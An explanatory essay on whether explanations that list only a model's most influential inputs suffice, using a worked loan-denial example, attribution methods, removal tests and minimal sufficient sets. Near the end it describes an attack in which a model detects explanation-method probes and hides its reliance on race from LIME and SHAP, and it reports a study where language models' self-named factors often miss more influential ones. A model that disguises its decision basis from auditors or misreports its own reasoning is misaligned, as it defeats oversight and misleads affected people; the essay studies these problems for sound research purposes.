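# Whether Showing Only the Influential Inputs Is Enough to Explain a Model's Decision

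## What an explanation that shows only the influential inputs is

A machine-learning model turns a list of inputs into an output, such as a score or a yes-or-no decision. An input, or *feature*, is one piece of information about the case, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a pixel in a scan. Large models combine their inputs using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model made a particular decision by reading those numbers. So a bank or hospital that has to explain a decision usually names only the few inputs that influenced it most. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) named this kind of account a *feature-highlighting explanation* in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

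This kind of explanation is common, at least in finance. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which 118 firms answered, 81% of those using AI had some method for explaining its outputs. The two most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs, and Shapley values (64%), which give each input a share of the output.

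### One denied loan

Suppose a lender's model has three inputs, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): $M$ for a missed payment, $L$ for low savings and $N$ for no credit history. The model outputs 1 (deny the loan) if $M = 1$, or if $L$ and $N$ are both 1. Otherwise it outputs 0 (approve the loan).

One applicant has all three marks against her. The model's output is 1, and the lender writes back with a two-word reason: "missed payment".

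The lender's reason is true, since a missed payment is enough for a denial under this model whatever else is in the file. But the lender has left out two other facts that would have led to the same denial without the missed payment.

### What the recipient sees

Her letter is a ranked list cut down to one entry. Longer lists often come with percentages. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, reproduce a sample that insurance supervisors drew up for a car insurance customer: driving history 40%, vehicle type 30%, location 20%. (These add up to 90%. The customer never learns where the last tenth came from.)

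For an image, the usual display is a heat map, also known as a saliency map, which colours the pixels or patches by their influence. For text, it is a set of highlighted words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example in which highlighting revealed a fault that the classifier's accuracy did not. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. But the highlighted words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of the email header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

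When a model's input is a graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms joined by bonds, the explanation shows the influential nodes and edges.

### Finding the influential inputs

Most of these displays are based on *attributions*, numbers for how much each input pushed a particular output up or down. An attribution only means something relative to a *reference point*, the case or average that the actual case is compared with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people already reason this way when they blame an outcome on a cause, implicitly comparing it with what happens without that cause. For an image model, the reference point might be an all-black image. For the loan, it could be a clean file, with $M = L = N = 0$, or the average over all applicants.

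**Gradients.** The quickest method measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In that model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is more complex, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image, and the weights in that sum are the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes all of these weights. Each pixel's value on the map is the largest absolute gradient across its colour channels.

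A gradient can be zero for an input that mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output. The same thing happens with the denied applicant. The lender's rule itself has no slopes, but the formula $M + LN - MLN$ agrees with it on every possible file and is smooth in between. At her values all three slopes are zero, because for each input, the other two are already enough for a denial.

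The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference point $x'$ to the actual case $x$.

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Starting from the clean file, all three inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point of the walk. The slope for $M$ is $1 - \alpha^2$, which integrates to 2/3. The slopes for $L$ and $N$ are both $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which integrates to 1/6. The three attributions add up to 1, exactly the difference between her output and the clean file's. (This holds for integrated gradients in general.)

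One can also remove an input and see how the output changes. Most models can't run with an input missing, so each method needs a way to handle the gap. Some put in a neutral value such as zero, others average over many plausible values, and others train a separate model without the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 existing methods by how they handle the gap, what aspect of the model's behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results.

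The simplest version removes one input at a time, and it fails on the loan decision. $L$ and $N$ together still produce a denial when $M$ is removed, and $M$ still produces one when either $L$ or $N$ is removed, so every input scores zero. When a decision has more than one sufficient ground, inputs have to be removed in combination to show any influence.

**LIME.** Ribeiro and colleagues do this by sampling. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), first describes the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then goes like this:

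1. Make many copies of the case with random parts switched off.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give the copies more weight the closer they are to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the results, with at most $K$ parts allowed a non-zero weight.

The fitted weights are the explanation, and $K$ keeps it short by limiting how many inputs it includes. The loan example has only eight possible files. If all eight count equally, the best fit is $0.75M + 0.25L + 0.25N$. With $K = 1$, only $M$ remains, as in the lender's letter.

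The fit is rough, though. For this applicant it gives 1.25, while the model's output is 1. The result also depends heavily on which files count as close. If most of the weight goes to her own file and the three that differ from it in a single input, all the fitted weights shrink towards zero, because those files are all denials too. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is far from linear even near the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

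**SHAP.** *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on three conditions for attributions. First, the attributions plus the average output should add up to the actual output. Second, an absent input should get zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its attribution should not fall. The paper proves that, for a given way of treating missing inputs, only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. These values come from the theory of how to divide the gains of a joint project.

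Let $F$ be the set of all inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when input $i$ becomes known, given that the inputs in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of learning the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all orders.

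To work this out for the applicant, suppose that each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Five of the eight possible files lead to a denial, so the average output is 5/8, or 0.625. Learning that $M = 1$ takes the expectation straight to 1. Learning only that $L = 1$ takes it to 0.75, because a denial then needs either $M$ or $N$, and the same goes for learning only that $N = 1$. Any two of her three values bring it to 1. There are six orders in which to learn them:

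| Order | $M$ adds | $L$ adds | $N$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, L, N | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| M, N, L | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| L, M, N | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| L, N, M | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| N, M, L | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| N, L, M | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Average** | **0.208** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

The averages add up to 0.375, which is the gap between her output of 1 and the average output of 0.625. A lender could report that the missed payment made up 56% of the decision.

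That 56% is less solid than it sounds. Measured from the clean file instead of the average applicant, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the missed payment's share becomes 67%. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed. (Here the Shapley values from the clean file agree with integrated gradients, but they needn't. For the smaller of two numbers, with a reference point of zero and an actual case of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit everything to the first number, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".)

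The independence assumption also affects the result. Real applicants with no credit history may well have low savings more often than others do, and then the averages depend on whether the missing inputs vary freely or in line with the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over the missing inputs given the known ones, then offer independence as a simplification that makes the averages easier to compute. Three inputs require eight averages, but thirty require more than a billion, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from samples.

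A language model can also name the factors behind its own answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested such lists on eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each of 100 made-up client profiles with 18 fields, the models picked one of 13 financial advisors and named the three fields that mattered most. To measure a field's necessity, the researchers changed it and counted how often the recommendation changed. To measure its sufficiency, they masked the other 17 fields and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. On either measure, some unnamed field scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones in about 58% of the responses.

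More reasoning improved the choice of fields. For GPT-5.4, the rate on the sufficiency measure fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. The rates were much lower (26% for necessity, 9% for sufficiency) when the task was to rate risky prompts, but each of those prompts contained only three or four risk factors, so there was little to leave out. These lists do carry information about the model, but they don't reliably contain the three most influential fields.

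Attributions themselves cover every input. The applicant has a Shapley value for each of the three inputs, and the lender withholds two of those values by showing only the first on the list.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Is "missed payment" a sufficient explanation? That depends on what it has to be sufficient for.

In the strict sense, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines formally, a set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if holding those inputs at their actual values fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The full list of inputs always qualifies, so the interesting sets are those that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. The missed payment, $M$, is such a set on its own. Looser versions treat sufficiency as a matter of degree. One metric in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps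 only the top few inputs, blanks out the rest and measures how much of the model's original confidence remains. The sufficiency score of Pawar and colleagues is based on a similar idea. $M$ is sufficient but not *necessary*, because the model would have denied the loan even without the missed payment.

That is why the letter is not enough for an applicant who wants a loan. Suppose she pays what she owes, gets the missed payment off her record and applies again. The model denies her again because she still has low savings and no credit history. By contrast, the engineer who saw "Posting" highlighted had enough to stop trusting the classifier, and could then clean the data and retrain it. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at some twenty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), and found that machine-learning engineers checking their own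 models were the most common users of explanations. An engineer who finds a display too thin can run the model again with different inputs, whereas the applicant has only the letter.

Whether the letter is legally sufficient is a separate question. US credit rules require a lender to give specific reasons for a denial, in practice no more than four, and forbid leaving out any "principal reason". But as Barocas and colleagues point out, neither the statutes nor the regulation properly define a principal reason, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Missed payment" is therefore specific enough. It is much less clear whether the lender may leave out the savings and the credit history, and their attributions of 0.083 each are not enough to decide it.

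Listing all three reasons would be safer for the lender, but it would not tell the applicant that she could get the loan by clearing the missed payment and fixing either her savings or her credit history. Advising her to clear the missed payment and build up some savings would tell her how to get approved, but it could still fail to meet the legal requirements because it omits her lack of credit history.

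## Settling what the recipient must be able to do

The explanation "missed payment" could go to the applicant, a loan officer who has to sign off on the denial, the engineer who maintains the model, or an auditor. Each needs it for a different purpose, so the first step is to state who the recipient is and what they must be able to do after reading it.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl et al., 2025) sorts recipients into four groups. Developers debug the model, operators (such as doctors and bankers) use its outputs in their own decisions, validators check it for fairness and compliance, and subjects are the people it affects. One person can belong to several groups, and a single applicant may have three different tasks, so it is safer to start from the task than from the group.

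| Task | Usual recipient | What "missed payment" gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or doubt the output | Loan officer | A reason to weigh against their own judgement | Whether the file holds other grounds for denial |
| Check it for error | Applicant | One fact to look up | The other facts that could be wrong |
| Contest it | Applicant | Something to object to | Why a missed payment should count |
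| Get a different result | Applicant | One thing to fix | What else she has to fix |
| Repair the model | Engineer | Evidence that the model uses $M$ | The second route to a denial, through $L$ and $N$ |
| Audit it for discrimination | Auditor | One reason in one case | Results for whole groups of applicants |

Suppose the applicant wants to check for errors, and the lender has mixed up her records with someone else's. She has never missed a payment and has plenty of savings. Her true file has only one mark, the lack of a credit history, and the model approves such files. From the letter, she can find the first mistake but not the second. She gets the payment record corrected, the lender runs the model again with $M = 0$ and $L = N = 1$, and the model denies her again. A printout of her three inputs, even without attributions, would have shown her both mistakes.

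The loan officer has a similar problem. An officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's fault may want to override the denial, but the letter doesn't show that the model would have denied the applicant even without the missed payment.

Even a large stack of letters can mislead an auditor. Suppose all eight possible files are equally common, and the lender names only the input that pushed hardest towards denial. Five files lead to a denial. Four of those letters cite a missed payment, and the fifth cites either low savings or no credit history, because the two tie. So "no credit history" appears in at most one letter out of five, although it is part of a sufficient set in two of the five denials. If the people without a credit history are mostly young or recent immigrants, the letters will understate how much the model disadvantages them.

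### The case for a short list

None of this proves that the lender should have sent more. The strongest argument for short explanations comes from how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 social science publications and reported that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. Miller points out that the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

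They manage this partly because the question limits what the answer must cover. According to Miller, people ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, called the *foil*. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in photographs. A user asks why it labelled one a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the difference in legs is enough to answer the question.

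*Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, uses an argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton to explain why this works. Someone who answers a contrastive question only has to understand the difference between the two cases, and so can give a complete explanation without knowing all the causes. If the argument is right, a short answer is not only convenient but can also omit most of the causes and still fully answer the question.

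A technically complete explanation can also fail because it contains more than the reader can take in, as Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. The lender could easily send the applicant every input if there were only three, but if there were sixty, most with almost no influence on the decision, she might never find the one she could have checked.

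### Whose question does the list answer?

The words "eight legs" can explain why an animal isn't a beetle, but they would be useless to someone who asked why it isn't an octopus.

In Miller's imagined conversation, the user does ask about the octopus, and the program has to give a different answer, that it only classifies arthropods. Selection works there because the program receives a question before it answers and can receive another afterwards, whereas the lender wrote its letter without receiving any question.

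The loan model approves a file only if it is clean, has only low savings against it, or has only a missing credit history against it. Suppose the applicant asks why the model denied her and approved her sister, whose only mark against her is low savings. The two women differ in the missed payment and the credit history, and changing just one of these would still leave the applicant denied. The other two approved files also differ from hers in the missed payment and at least one other mark. So "missed payment" is only part of the difference between her and any approved applicant.

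A second applicant has a missed payment and low savings but does have a credit history. He differs from the sister only in the missed payment. The two-word letter is a complete answer for him, and clearing the missed payment would get him the loan. The lender sends both applicants the same letter, and neither can tell from it whether clearing the missed payment would be enough.

Miller's findings therefore support a short list chosen with a particular foil in mind. The reference point in an attribution method is a foil of sorts, but the lender or its software picks it, and few applicants would think to ask why they scored higher than the average of all possible files.

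The lender could add that people who miss payments default more often. Going by Miller's review, that wouldn't satisfy her either, because people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a causal explanation. Builders of medical software faced a similar complaint decades ago.

### An earlier dispute, over rules without reasons

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics using hand-written if-then rules. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history, one developer added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that if the rules were in English, physicians could use them too. Later versions let a user type WHY repeatedly to move up from one rule to the next.

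For example, MYCIN might ask whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. If the user typed WHY, it replied that the answer would help to settle whether the patient was immunosuppressed, and printed the rule connecting the two. These displays were faithful, since the program did use those rules. The team expected them to persuade physicians to accept the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, opens with the claim that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A later survey of 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

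Clancey ran into trouble when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program contained nothing about bones or teeth because it could apply the rule without that knowledge. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey calls what was missing *support* knowledge. The program also lacked *strategic* knowledge, the reasons for doing things in a particular order. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

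Clancey thought that how far the program's explanation should go depends on its purpose and on what the listener already knows, which is very close to Miller's view. The story behind the tetracycline rule soon reaches chemical bonding, and most readers are content once they hear that the drug discolours teeth. But the program did not contain that fact, the one most worth selecting. The lender's letter has the same gap. The reason a missed payment should count is not an input, so no list of inputs, however long, will contain it.

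Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. The test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large a dose. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. A trace of the program's steps could answer their questions about how it had calculated something, but not their questions about why its action was reasonable or what its own questions meant. For example, one user couldn't tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

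Traces could also be too long. The program's account of one thyroid check listed every update to its internal records, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse a physician than to help. So a display can give readers too much detail and still leave out what they want.

To fix this, Swartout had a second program write the advisor from a store of medical facts and general principles, and keep a record of how it derived each step. When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, the old version's reply was that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. The new version could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose when calcium is high.

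Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, put the question to users. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the outputs of a simulated expert system for auditing, with three types of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification of it and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. That supports Clancey and Swartout on what professionals find convincing. But the sample was small, and the outcome was acceptance. For a recipient who has to decide whether to accept or doubt an output, an explanation that raises acceptance of wrong advice does harm. (Whether explanations improve people's decisions is a separate experimental question.)

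A trained loan model is harder to justify than MYCIN was. Experts wrote MYCIN's rules and could at least try to give reasons for them, although Clancey found that physicians often couldn't. Nobody wrote the loan model's weights, so although the lender can argue that missed payments are a sensible thing to count, it constructs that defence afterwards. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see even MYCIN's justifications as after-the-fact rationales that help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

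### Who got the explanations in practice

The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that engineers were the main users of explanations, also covered why explanations so rarely reached the people affected. One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain credit-risk models with Shapley values. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the values to check that the model relied on the same inputs a person would. The output expressed an input's influence as a percentage with a direction, for example that the applicant's age accounted for 55% of a decision. The organisation had not yet shown these figures to applicants but hoped to eventually.

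Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Some organisations worried that explanations would leak private data. Lists of influential inputs also often clashed with domain experts' intuitions, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation with no causal basis. An engineer can use such a clash. At another organisation, which analysed video of drivers' faces, heat maps showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An applicant who received an equally odd explanation could do little except distrust it.

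Even for engineers, the displays were useful only one case at a time. The same video team could study the heat maps for a single clip but found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. An engineer who wants to know how often a fault occurs needs something other than individual explanations.

Bhatt and colleagues recommend settling the purpose of an explanation first. The organisation should identify the recipients, ask what they would need to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and find out what they will do with the explanation. Once it has written down the requirements, it should go back to the recipients. Following this advice takes little effort, and the interviews suggest it was needed, since organisations generally had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

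### Fitting the explanation to the reader

More recently, Dhar and colleagues tried to match methods to their four groups systematically. They assign gradient attributions, LIME and SHAP to developers and validators. For subjects such as the loan applicant, they recommend counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They base the matching on argument and earlier literature and did not test it on users, but it agrees with the loan example.

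Another approach keeps the attributions and changes the wording. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system in which language models turn one fixed set of SHAP values into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One model plans the text, another writes it and a third checks it against the values. In one stroke case, the third model caught an error in a patient's draft, which listed hypertension as a reason for a positive prediction although its SHAP value counted against that prediction. In tests on diabetes and stroke predictions, the system's texts for patients and clinicians beat all 11 alternatives, but simpler single-prompt methods did better for data scientists.

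Better wording doesn't change the evidence, though, so it can't add what the attributions lack, such as how the applicant's low savings and missing credit history combined to affect the decision.

Rewording also doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know what an input means, which was the third kind of question in Swartout's trials. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a lender who blames a denial on low "income" and low "character". Anyone can understand "income", but "character" could mean almost anything. Their Feature Understandability Scale is a questionnaire for measuring how understandable inputs are before anyone builds the model. They had 1,440 people each rate three of nine inputs from lending, medicine and hiring, such as debt, credit score and tumour stage. They used half the sample to find the scale's structure and the other half to confirm it.

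The result is eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements fall into two groups, one about the input itself ("I know what this feature measures") and one about its link to the outcome ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). A model that put all the statements in one group fitted the data much worse, so knowing what an input means and finding it a sensible basis for the decision are partly separate.

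The scale measures how well people think they understand an input, and nobody tested whether they were right. The second group of statements also comes close to measuring approval, since one of them is about whether it is fair for the input to influence the outcome. An applicant could fully understand "missed payment" and still give it a low score for fairness.

A lender could use the scores to choose inputs that are both predictive and easy to understand. In *Improving Explanations* (2026), Rossberg and colleagues tried this on two datasets and kept classification performance high, with explanations that looked more understandable at face value. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) then had people judge the results. When people compared explanations directly, they generally had a better understanding of those with the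 more understandable inputs. When they rated each explanation on its own, the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was small or the two sets of inputs overlapped. The separate ratings are closer to an applicant's situation, because she sees only one letter.

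## Checking that the shown inputs are enough for the model

A loan applicant may understand "missed payment" as an explanation, but it doesn't help her if the missed payment made no difference to the model. The lender can check this by running the model twice more, once with only the shown inputs and once with only the others.

### Keeping the shown inputs, then removing them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a score for each of these runs. ERASER is a benchmark for language models, with seven datasets in which people marked the words that support the correct answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ when it reads the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation shows. Then

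$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the probability of the model's original prediction when the model is given only the shown words. A good explanation scores close to zero, so the name is misleading: a high sufficiency score means that the words are not sufficient. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the shown words are removed instead, and a good explanation scores high.

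The lender can test its letter this way by using the model's output in place of the probability. Suppose the lender replaces each removed input with 0, as in the clean file.

1. Run the full file, with $M = L = N = 1$. The output is 1.
2. Keep $M$ and set $L$ and $N$ to 0. The output is still 1, so sufficiency is $1 - 1 = 0$, a perfect score.
3. Set $M$ to 0 and keep $L$ and $N$. The output is again 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is as bad as it gets here.

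DeYoung and colleagues read a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that the words did not influence the prediction. That would be a mistake here, because the other two marks cover for the missed payment when it is gone. The scores for other possible letters look like this:

| Inputs shown | Sufficiency (best is 0) | Comprehensiveness (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0 | 0 |
| $L$ | 1 | 0 |
| $L$, $N$ | 0 | 0 |
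| $M$, $L$ | 0 | 1 |
| $M$, $N$ | 0 | 1 |
| $M$, $L$, $N$ | 0 | 1 |

The explanation "missed payment and low savings" gets a perfect score on both tests, but it leaves out her missing credit history. Her low savings counted against her only because that history was missing.

For methods that rank every word, ERASER averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On movie reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word, and found that they agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked but scored lower on comprehensiveness, at 0.129. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights did barely better than the random ranking. An explanation that looks right to people can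 therefore be a poor guide to what the model used.

On a dataset of medical trial reports, even randomly chosen words had a slightly negative sufficiency score, meaning that the model was on average more confident when given only those words than when given the whole article. One possible reason for this odd result is that models behave unpredictably on text very unlike their training data.

### What to put in place of a removed input

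Setting the removed inputs to 0, as in the lender example, compares the applicant with someone who has a clean file. Replacing them with averages is less realistic, since the average of a yes-or-no input might be 0.5, a value no applicant can have. A third option is to sample values for the removed inputs and average the model's outputs. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, removing $M$ and $L$ from her file leaves a 75% chance of denial, so the comprehensiveness of "missed payment and low savings" falls from 1 to 0.25.

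Sampled values can be drawn independently of the remaining inputs or made to fit them, a choice that also came up in the definition of SHAP. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that drawing them independently is more common in practice, because realistic combinations are hard to sample. But suppose that every applicant without a credit history also has low savings. If the lender removes $M$ and $L$ and samples values that fit $N = 1$, every sample has low savings, so the model always denies the loan and comprehensiveness is 0. If the lender sets $M$ and $L$ to zero instead, comprehensiveness is 1, but only because the model was run on a file that no real applicant could have.

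The same letter about the same model can therefore score 1, 0.25 or 0. Filling in zeros is the right choice for an applicant who wants to know why she did worse than someone with a clean file. Sampling that ignores the remaining inputs suits an engineer who wants to know what the model's formula responds to and accepts some impossible files. Realistic sampling suits someone who wants to know how well the shown inputs predict the decision for actual applicants, though it can credit one input for information that input merely shares with another.

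Unnatural inputs are a particular problem for images and text. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that a classifier may do worse after losing part of an image because evidence is missing or just because what is left looks unfamiliar. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, report that filling the missing part crudely makes unimportant regions look important, and that filling it with realistic generated content reduces the problem. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. With all five, incomplete texts were much less unfamiliar to models that had also seen such texts in training. But the developer has to train the model this way in advance, because a lender that retrains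 its model after the denial would be testing a different model from the one that made the decision.

The distortion can also make an influential input look unimportant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two inputs whose data points all lie on a ring. The output varies with the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP combines input values from different data points. Many of these combinations fall off the ring, where the function's values cancel out the first input's effect. The researchers fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes points off the ring. If an input's average SHAP value is then small, one can safely drop that input.

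Someone could also exploit this weakness on purpose. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues reran an attack by Slack and colleagues on records of defendants in Florida. The attacker's model first predicts whether its input is a real record or one that an explanation method made up. It bases its decisions on race alone for real defendants and on two meaningless extra inputs for made-up ones. LIME never ranked race among the top three inputs. In a version of the attack designed for SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for only 42% of the defendants tested.

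### Minimal sufficient sets

A removal test tries one replacement, or a sample of them. The strict definition of sufficiency covers them all. For a model $\kappa$ and an actual case $v$, a set of inputs $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

That is, every possible file that matches hers on $S$ gets the same decision. Researchers call a sufficient set an *abductive explanation* if it is *minimal*, meaning that removing any input would make it insufficient.

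The applicant has exactly two such sets, $\{M\}$ and $\{L, N\}$, which explain the scores in the table. A letter gets a perfect sufficiency score if it contains all of either set, and a perfect comprehensiveness score if it contains at least one input from each set.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe a simple method for finding a minimal sufficient set. It starts with all the inputs, tries dropping each one in turn, and puts it back if the decision could now change. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, warn that the result can depend strongly on the order. If the lender tries to drop $M$ first, it can, because $L$ and $N$ are enough, but it then has to keep both. If it starts with $L$, it can drop $L$ and $N$ but has to keep $M$. So the applicant's letter could give the reason as "missed payment"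 or as "low savings and no credit history", depending on the order of the columns.

Either reason alone is an incomplete explanation. In an example from Biradar and colleagues, a customer's loan approval has three minimal sufficient sets: credit score, bank balance, and age together with the purpose of the loan. If the customer sees only the last, they can't tell whether their credit score played any role, although it would have been enough by itself. A lender that knows both of our applicant's sets, however, can predict that clearing the missed payment won't get her the loan.

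With three inputs, the lender could easily list every minimal sufficient set. But suppose a model checks for 20 marks against an applicant and denies anyone with at least 10. Someone with all 20 marks has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, one for each way of choosing 10 marks.

Biradar and colleagues propose three ways to condense the minimal sufficient sets into one score per input. The Holler-Packel index is the number of these sets that contain the input. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but gives a set of $k$ inputs a weight of $1/k$. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the input.

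| Index | $M$ | $L$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the model that hid its use of race, all three indices ranked race first for at least 84% of the defendants tested, far more than LIME or SHAP did.

The indices don't show which inputs work together, though. For example, an applicant can have any of four marks, A, B, C and D. One model denies a loan to anyone with both A and B or both C and D. Another denies it to anyone with both A and C or both B and D. For an applicant with all four marks, every index gives the same scores under both models. But clearing A and B would get that applicant a loan under the second model and not under the first.

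### What exact answers cost

The lender can check all eight files by hand. For a neural network, even checking whether one set is sufficient is NP-complete, as Bassan and colleagues point out, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding a minimal set takes one such check per input. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is harder and can take exponentially many checks. Refaeli and colleagues proved that this is true even for a network that only adds up small components, each of which uses a few inputs.

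The problem is much easier if each component depends on only one input. The loan model can be written this way, with $M$ worth two points, $L$ and $N$ worth one each, and a denial for anyone with at least two. The applicant has four points. Changing both $L$ and $N$ would remove only two, leaving enough for a denial, so $M$ alone is sufficient. But even for additive networks, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that the checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

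Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. They build this network so that any set of inputs sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the resulting set is too large, they undo some of the merging and try again. They also checked sets found by faster methods that offer no guarantees, and most of these were not sufficient.

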